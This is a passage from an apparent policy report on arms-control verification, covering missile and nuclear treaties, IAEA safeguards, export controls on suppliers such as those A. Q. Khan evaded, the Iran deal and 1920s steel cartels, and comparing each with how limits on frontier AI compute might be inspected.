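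American intelligence agencies believe Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The INF Treaty let both sides test sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials said Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and said the missile's longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres.

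Press reports say the United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Detection was fairly quick, even without inspectors, but the response took more than a decade. In the model of repeated cooperation described earlier, a slow response benefits a cheat as much as slow detection does.

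The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve this one. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile. American officials replied that looking at a missile would not show how far it could fly, and that Russia would have to destroy it. President Trump had another reason for leaving the treaty, which was that China had never joined and was free to build such missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* found that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump announced his plan to leave.

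### New START: limits that outlived the inspections

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. That was about 30% below the warhead limit in their 2002 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead even though a bomber can carry several, so the real warhead totals could be somewhat higher.

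New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required notifications and twice-yearly data exchanges, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and said Russia would return only if Washington ended its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States stopped in response. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but nobody could fully check that it did. The State Department (2025) could not confirm that Russia had kept to 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024, partly because Russia had been close to the limit when it last reported.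 The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that department reports after the suspension had found no large-scale activity above the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep the central limits while the two sides negotiated, but Trump declined and wanted a new agreement that included China. A week later Russia's foreign minister said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did (Associated Press' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026)). An American official said in Washington on 17 February that he knew of no such understanding, according to RFE/RL. Six months after the treaty expired, Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries had no arms-control dialogue.

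Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no limits, and no treaty now limits the size of the American or Russian arsenal. Reuters reports in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the leaders set no timetable and that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. The Arms Control Association is sceptical in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

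### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no routine inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Russia's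 president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, two decades after the convention opened for signature.

A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an inspector who finds one learns little about whether it is used for weapons. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention but failed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the technology, which made those disputes harder to settle.

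### When inspections reassure one side and weaken the other

Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse to let arms inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn things that could help the other side win a war. Rivals often say that they cannot disarm because the other side might cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, since unrestricted inspections could remove that fear and save both sides the cost of an arms race.

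In their model, one country agrees not to arm and receives concessions in return. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k its cost. Let G be what the country would gain by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and S the benefit of the agreement that it would lose. If we leave out discounting over a single period, the country keeps the agreement when

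[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. A country that cheats loses S if inspectors detect the attempt before it succeeds, or if it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapon. Countries that can arm faster need closer inspection because their attempts are more likely to succeed. Suppose S = 20, G = 60 and k = 1. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, the right side is 5, and inspectors need at least a 17% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the right side is 11, and inspectors need at least a 44% chance of detecting it.

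The inspected country will also refuse inspections that reveal so much that the other side would do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Suppose that in this example it can safely accept a detection chance of up to 30%. An agreement is then possible if secret arming has a 10% chance of success. At 20%, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would still prefer a reliable one to an arms race.

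In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies would almost certainly notice it. They failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could also produce. Inspectors could have checked compliance, but British officials feared that inspections would reveal how poorly Britain had prepared for war. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped anyone trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections there and at his palaces even after it had no banned weapons left to hide.

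The Biological Weapons Convention fits the pattern less well. Governments signed it even though they could not monitor each other from outside and had not agreed to inspections, which should have prevented an agreement. A likely reason is that the United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little more by signing.

Secrecy also cannot fully explain why the 1963 talks failed. Khrushchev had accepted two or three inspections in principle, and four more would not obviously have exposed much more. In Washington, conservative senators and the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff distrusted anything short of near-certain detection. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can use such demands to block a deal only because full inspection is too dangerous to accept. That may be true in general, but it does not settle how much certainty a legislature will require.

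### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

A data centre's location and chip count are fairly safe to disclose. Satellites already show the largest sites, so a register would add little to an enemy's list of targets, although a government might object to revealing smaller military ones. Records of chip use are more sensitive. Daley warns that they could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Rerunning training would put even more at risk, because it requires the model's weights.

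The trade-off is therefore more severe at lower limits. Satellites and chip counts, which reveal little, can provide much of the evidence needed to check a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, but a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP needs the most intrusive methods. A lower limit would constrain developers more, but a security service would find it harder to accept.

The problem is worse for model weights than it was for missiles. A Soviet inspector who saw an American missile could learn something about its design but could not take the missile away. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who copied them would have the model without paying for the training.

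Like the sensor at Votkinsk, the hashes and one-word verdicts described in the previous section would give inspectors the answer to their question and hide everything else. Daley considers it unproven that this can work for a whole inspection system against a hostile state. He also expects better AI to make both inspection and spying easier. The software that detects a forbidden run could also work out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports, and a rival could store those reports and analyse them years later with better tools. If a government responds by sharing less, its rivals become less certain that it is complying and ask for more access.

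Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspection agency as one remedy. Such an agency might help, but both sides would have to believe that no intelligence service had infiltrated it. The United Nations inspections in Iraq are a bad precedent, because the CIA infiltrated the teams.

### Did these treaties restrain anyone?

Sceptics suspect that governments sign only agreements that barely constrain them. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, calls it naive to expect agreements with adversaries to reduce the risk of war. The record gives him some support. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty let the superpowers continue the underground tests that their militaries wanted. When the US Senate debated the INF Treaty, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed that the Soviet Union could aim its longer-range missiles at the same European targets as the missiles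 the treaty banned. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and later the INF Treaty, when it decided that they no longer served American security.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in arms-control talks: disarmament, stability and advantage. The Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Signing a treaty therefore does not show that a government wanted restraint for its own sake.

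There is also good evidence that agreements changed what governments did. American generals and weapons laboratories pressed for tests throughout the moratorium, but the United States held none until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under the INF Treaty, Moscow destroyed 654 modern SS-20 missiles, each with three warheads, although it had earlier proposed a freeze that would have let it keep them. The United States planned to test a missile of the banned type in the month the treaty ended, which suggests that the ban had been holding it back, though the missile was also a response to Russia's violation. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse.

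A government can want to cut its arsenal and still need a treaty to do it. In what game theorists call a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it can count on the other to show restraint too, and an agreement that records this preference also changes what they do. The INF Treaty seems to be such a case once Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to eliminate the missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that signing a treaty does little to restrain a party that prefers to cheat when nobody can check.

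Even the successful treaties tended to move the competition elsewhere. The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships while other rearmament continued, and the test ban moved nuclear testing underground. A compute cap would similarly give developers strong reasons to put more effort into better algorithms.

### What AI shares with missiles, and what it lacks

Frontier AI resembles missiles in its dependence on large equipment and biological weapons in its overlap with ordinary business.

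| | Land-based missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Silos are easy to see, mobile launchers harder | Large data centres are easy to see, small ones harder |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Most of the work on AI chips |
| Copying | A factory has to build each one | Anyone with access can copy the weights |
| Destruction | Inspectors can watch it | Inspectors can watch chips being destroyed, but cannot prove that no copy of the weights remains |
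| Meaning of the limit | 500 kilometres stays 500 kilometres | The same FLOP yield a more capable model each year |

The effect of a small violation may matter most. If Russia had secretly deployed 50 warheads beyond New START's limit of 1,550, it would have had about 3% more than allowed, and the United States could still have retaliated. A single hidden training run, however, might produce a system that no legal model could match. In this respect, a ban on superintelligence is closer to a limit of zero nuclear weapons than to New START's limit. Coe and Vaynman explain that a limit of zero needs much closer monitoring because cheating changes the balance of power more.

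Missile treaties also relied on each side's ability to destroy the other even after being attacked. Daley doubts that AI rivals would have a similar reason for restraint if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. He therefore examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them, without capping capability. This would suit countries that expect to remain close competitors and fear being surprised, but a country that expected to win outright would have little reason to join.

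Arms control has one advantage with AI that it lacked with missiles. Each superpower could build missiles without help from the other or its allies, whereas most advanced AI chips still depend on the same few suppliers. The governments that host those suppliers can withhold chips and machinery from a country that refuses inspections, as nuclear suppliers have done with reactor fuel and enrichment equipment.

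## What did nuclear inspections and trade controls stop, and what did they miss?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The rules against their spread combine inspections with controls on suppliers, as many proposals for AI would. These rules have failed several times, and since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to check what has happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

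### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, but commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. These countries were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and the same promise from their neighbours. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. A member can leave on three months' notice.

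The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise through safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to reveal whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but the five recognised nuclear powers choose which facilities to offer. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded only that material in those five countries' selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow.

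The IAEA's record comes almost entirely from countries that had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The agency has never had to check limits on the arsenals of the strongest powers. An AI agreement modelled closely on the NPT would let the United States and China continue developing frontier AI and stop everyone else. That would be easier to enforce, but it would not restrain the two countries whose race matters most.

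### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually with centrifuges that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the used fuel.

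Each country declares its material and the design of its plants. Inspectors then check whether the books balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples. Between visits, seals show whether anybody has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. Inspectors also have to allow for the possibility that an operator might replace real fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Borrowing would work just as well with AI chips.

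The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn each type of material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | One significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
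| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times help to determine how often inspectors visit. As *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains, the agency assumes that the country has already built the necessary workshops and tested the rest of the bomb, and it tries to detect a diversion in about the time the conversion would take. Visits alone can hardly achieve this for metal. If inspectors come once a month, a country that removes plutonium metal the day after they leave could make it into bomb parts before they return.

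At large plants, even a small measurement error can hide a lot of missing plutonium. A big reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If its measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could go missing without showing up in them. Inspectors respond by accounting for the plutonium more often and relying more on cameras, but some error always remains.

The agency aims to deter governments by making early detection likely enough, though not certain. Its glossary gives an example in which inspectors checking fresh fuel have a 50% chance of noticing a gross defect. If the defect remained in place and the checks were independent, four such inspections would raise the chance to 94%. No country is known to have secretly taken a bomb's worth of safeguarded material. Countries that cheated built separate plants or expelled the inspectors first.

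### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared fuel in place. After Iraq's defeat, the United Nations Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. They discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method from the 1940s that most experts considered obsolete. An Iraqi defector helped expose this work.

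After invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking whether countries' declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to an optional agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it reports on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up tiny particles of enriched uranium, which can reveal what happened in a building years earlier. About 140 countries now apply the protocol.

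The inspectors did better in Iraq the second time. In March 2003 the IAEA's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies did not believe this and invaded, but they found no such evidence either.

### North Korea's early detection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. It claimed to have separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Plutonium slowly decays into other elements, so a sample's composition shows when it was last purified. The IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs then pointed to two hidden waste sites, which North Korea refused to let inspectors examine.

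The inspectors had done their job well, but in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT and suspended the decision only after talks with the United States. In a 1994 deal it froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, and without it North Korea would have made considerably more plutonium. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

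The first incriminating samples came fourteen years before the test, so slow detection was not the problem. In a war, North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of them in 2024 (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

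### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and A. Q. Khan

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which publishes guidelines on what its members should sell and on what conditions. One part covers reactors, fuel and other specially designed nuclear equipment, which buyers should place under IAEA safeguards. The other part, added after the discoveries in Iraq, covers goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as certain machine tools. The guidelines have legal force only once a government writes them into its own law, and members can make exceptions, as they did for India in 2008.

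Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found ways round such controls. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them for its bomb programme. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered components from companies in several countries and shipped many of them through Dubai. Some of the companies did not know the components' real purpose. A factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the suppliers' group, made centrifuge parts for Libya.

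Intelligence agencies, not nuclear inspectors, broke up Khan's network. In October 2003 they traced centrifuge parts to a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and the owner diverted it to Italy for a search. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in early 2004. The Security Council then required every country to control exports of goods like these parts. The requirement closed a legal gap, but it did not give every customs service the staff to enforce it.

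Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, counts between six and 59 makers for each controlled nuclear good, but only one to three at many steps in making AI chips. Suppose each maker has an independent 5% chance each year of supplying a forbidden customer. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 14% with three makers, 26% with six and 95% with 59. The 5% is invented, but the comparison is a strong argument that governments could control chip production more tightly than they ever controlled centrifuges.

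The nuclear record is less reassuring about what happens after a chip leaves the factory. Nuclear suppliers sell a few reactors to customers they know, while AI chips sell in the millions, and a buyer who cannot get them from the maker may find a reseller. A. Q. Khan's customers also needed years of engineering to make their centrifuges work, whereas a smuggled chip works once it is in a suitable server.

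### How the 2015 deal limited Iran

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions when Iran refused to stop enriching. In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief.

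For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors. It could keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which 7.4 kilograms would be uranium-235 at the permitted enrichment. This is less than a third of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity, so Iran could not have made even one bomb from its permitted stock. Iran also removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

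Inspectors tracked uranium from the mines onward and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed its own hidden supply of both uranium and parts. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a dispute procedure had to end within 24 days. Critics said this gave Iran time to clean up, and defenders replied, correctly, that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. Computing leaves no such traces. In 24 days, the 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples could complete about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times MIRI's proposed limit, and the operator could then erase the records.

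The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water that it corrected. President Trump nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or support for armed groups abroad. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to break them in July 2019. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching to 60%.

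Enriching uranium from 60% to the 90% typical of weapons takes little extra work, because nearly all the unwanted uranium-238 has already been removed. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has 26 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60% has two for every three. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of 60% uranium, for June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has similarly warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

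Supporters of the Iran nuclear deal say its inspections worked and American politics destroyed it. Critics point out that Iran kept its knowledge and thousands of centrifuges, so it could expand its programme again quickly. Both are right, but the order of events favours the supporters, because Iran broke the limits only after losing much of what it had bargained for.

### Snapback and the strikes on Iran

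The 2015 Iran deal included a mechanism, which became known as snapback, to prevent a Security Council veto from blocking sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, and Russia could not use its own veto to stop them.

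On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American forces later struck three nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). France, Germany and Britain then triggered the snapback mechanism, which restored UN sanctions on 27 September 2025.

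Snapback worked as designed, but Russia and China still found ways to weaken it. The sanctions came with a panel of experts to report violations, but the Council never approved its members. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports Russia's argument that the meeting had no legal basis because the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025. The sanctions remain in force, according to the Associated Press, but governments that reject them have little reason to apply them.

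The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. A June memorandum would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium while Washington waived sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. Its ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Its president has offered verification as part of a wider agreement.

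By late November, talks had stalled over the enriched uranium, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iranian MPs were also debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). On 23 November, Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026) reported that the chairman of parliament's national security committee had said MPs could quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided to leave.

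The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, which inspections alone could not have done. They also left inspectors unable to monitor the material that matters most. Even if Iran reopened every site tomorrow, inspectors would have to reconstruct more than a year of its movements. A similar gap in monitoring a data centre could be worse, because the owner can copy and move the weights from a completed training run within hours.

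### Why so few countries have the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy forecast, but the forecast may have failed for reasons other than inspections and trade controls. Around 30 countries have explored or pursued nuclear weapons, and many gave up without any inspector catching them.

Sweden studied building a bomb for years, then dropped the idea, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on other weapons. South Korea cancelled a planned reprocessing plant in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which it relied on for protection. Taiwan ended its programme in 1988, also under American pressure, after a senior scientist working for the CIA had defected. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them as the Cold War ended and white rule neared its end. IAEA inspectors arrived afterwards and checked that the nuclear material was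 accounted for.

Comparing NPT members with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect, because countries that did not want the bomb were the most willing to sign. Even so, safeguards forced any country that cheated to build a whole secret supply chain, which took longer and gave spies more to find. They also let countries see that their neighbours were not building bombs, which removed one of the main reasons to want one. In Taiwan and South Korea, the decisive pressure came from an ally that could withdraw its protection, and inspections helped that ally check the result.

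Lack of interest in nuclear weapons probably explains much of the remaining gap, but lack of interest would help much less with AI. A nuclear weapon earns no money, and a country with a strong ally may manage without one. Companies build frontier AI for profit, and armies want it too.

### What could an "IAEA for AI" copy?

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies use them. The MIRI draft and several other proposals build on the same comparison. Krawec (2026) examines each nuclear tool separately, which is more useful than asking whether AI resembles uranium in general. The following table pairs the nuclear tools described above with the AI methods from earlier sections.

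| Nuclear tool | Nearest equivalent for AI | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for material | Chip register, accounting for chip-hours | Well for counting chips, less well for checking their use |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras, network taps | Probably well, once engineers have tested the taps |
| Wiping surfaces for particles | Saved training records | Badly, because an operator can delete them |
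| Short-notice visits | Site inspections, interviews | Technically well, but model weights are at risk |
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | Badly, because the threshold keeps going out of date |
| Supplier controls | Controls on chips and chip-making machines | Very well at the factory, less well after the sale |

An AI agency would have no equivalent of particle sampling, which is a serious loss. Sampling exposed North Korea's false declaration and led inspectors to question Iran about activities that may have ended in 2003. With AI, monitors have to be in place while the chips are running, so an AI agency would depend much more on complete coverage from the first day than a nuclear agency does.

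The IAEA also had decades to learn from its mistakes. Governments founded it in 1957, agreed on full safeguards for NPT members in the early 1970s and adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq had shown what the earlier safeguards missed. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stayed about the same over those 40 years. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls several-fold each year, an AI agency would need to be able to revise its limits without a new treaty each time.

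A country can also take nuclear material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, such as powering submarines, after making arrangements with the agency. An AI treaty would need to close this gap because a military data centre can use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work, whereas submarines are few and their reactors differ from bombs.

The suppliers' rules may be the most useful thing to copy. Making chip sales conditional on inspections would put strong pressure on countries that import all their chips, and less on China, which makes some of its own. The condition would work against the United States only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea were willing to stop supplying the country they rely on for protection.

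## What happened when governments tried to limit steel production and subsidies?

Nearly every industrial government wants to keep a steel industry, whereas most countries manage without nuclear weapons. Some towns depend on steel mills for jobs, and armed forces need steel for tanks and ships. Governments therefore subsidise mills that lose money, which creates excess capacity, meaning that the world's mills can make more steel than buyers want. Companies and governments have tried for a century to limit competition in steel. Their attempts differ mainly in who set the limits and who could punish a breach.

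| Attempt | Who set the limit | Who could punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| International Steel Cartel, from 1926 | Steel companies | The cartel, with fines its members could renegotiate |
| European Community quotas, 1980–88 | The European Commission, with governments' assent | The Commission, with legally binding fines |
| Subsidy talks, 1989–92 and 2001–04 | Nobody, because the talks failed | Nobody |
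| Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, from 2016 | Each government for itself | Nobody |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | Governments, by treaty | Injured countries, with tariffs |

### The cartel of 1926

In September 1926 steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg founded the International Steel Cartel, hoping to raise prices by lowering output. According to Berger (1995), in *Les effets de la grande crise sur les relations franco-allemandes*, they agreed that Germany would get 40.45% of a base output of 25.3 million tonnes, France 31.89%, Belgium 12.57% and Luxembourg 8.55%. The rest went to the Saar, a German region then under international administration.

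Every quarter the cartel estimated demand for steel and divided the total among the national groups according to these shares. Each group paid $1 into a common fund for every tonne it made, and a fine of $4 for every tonne above its quota. A group that stayed below its quota got $2 back for each unused tonne, up to a tenth of the quota. A Swiss trust company checked the production figures.

A fixed fine deters only mills that would earn less than the fine on each extra tonne. A mill that could earn $6 on an extra tonne would still earn $2 after paying the $4 fine, so it would go on producing. Émile Mayrisch, the Luxembourg steelmaker who became the cartel's president, argued for a fine that would stop small firms but that large ones could sometimes profitably pay (Barthel, 2006, *Emile Mayrisch and the international steel pact of the 1920s*). He was modernising his own mills and expected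 them to exceed their quota. Some German steelmakers at first wanted a higher fine, but they changed their minds when orders recovered and they realised that they would be paying most of it.

The German group exceeded its quota immediately. Barthel reports that it paid $1.3 million into the fund in the first three months. A French newspaper cited by Berger put Germany's fines at $2.69 million for four months, but Barbezat, in *International Cooperation and Domestic Cartel Control*, found that the press had exaggerated them. At $4 a tonne, even the lower figure would mean that Germany produced about 325,000 tonnes over its quota, or an eighth more than its share of the base output. The French group also exceeded its quota, so often that a trade paper called it a kind of tradition.

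The companies reported this overproduction themselves and paid the fines, but the other members could not make Germany stop. France, Belgium and Luxembourg would not give up any of their shares, and German steelmakers threatened to leave. From 1927 the cartel lowered the fines for German companies and deliberately overestimated how much steel the market needed, which raised everyone's quota. Members admitted in private that they were keeping up a façade. They feared that an open failure would bring their governments back into the business.

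The Depression ended what was left of the first steel cartel. Members extended the agreement for a few months at a time from 1929 and freed most prices in August 1930. By September 1931, a French trade paper was discussing how to rebuild the cartel. The cartel that replaced it in 1933 set export quotas and prices for each product separately and no longer tried to control total output. Barbezat found that its members coordinated better than before and earned higher export prices. Limits on trade were easier to keep than limits on total production. *Cooperation and Rivalry in the International Steel Cartel, 1926–1933* (Barbezat 1989) points out that even the first cartel had managed to limit trade between its members, although it could not fix their shares of production.

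A fine for exceeding a compute threshold would have the same weakness as the cartel's fines if a company could earn more from the forbidden model than it would pay. The fine would be even weaker if the companies most likely to pay it helped set the amount.

### Compulsory quotas in the European Community

European steelmakers planned new mills in the boom of the early 1970s and opened them in the slump that followed. Figures in *The Steel Crisis in the United States and the European Community* (Tarr, 1988) imply that by 1977 the European Community's mills were using only 63% of their capacity. That year the European Commission, the Community's executive body, introduced voluntary production limits and some minimum prices.

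The most efficient producers had the least reason to comply. Around the Italian city of Brescia, some 80 small firms melted scrap into reinforcing bars so cheaply that they undercut everyone else, and they kept doing so despite threats of heavy penalties. The Commission eventually won them over with what amounted to a quota for exports to the rest of the Community. When the market worsened in 1980, the voluntary limits broke down under German pressure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West German steel industry bows to limits on production*.

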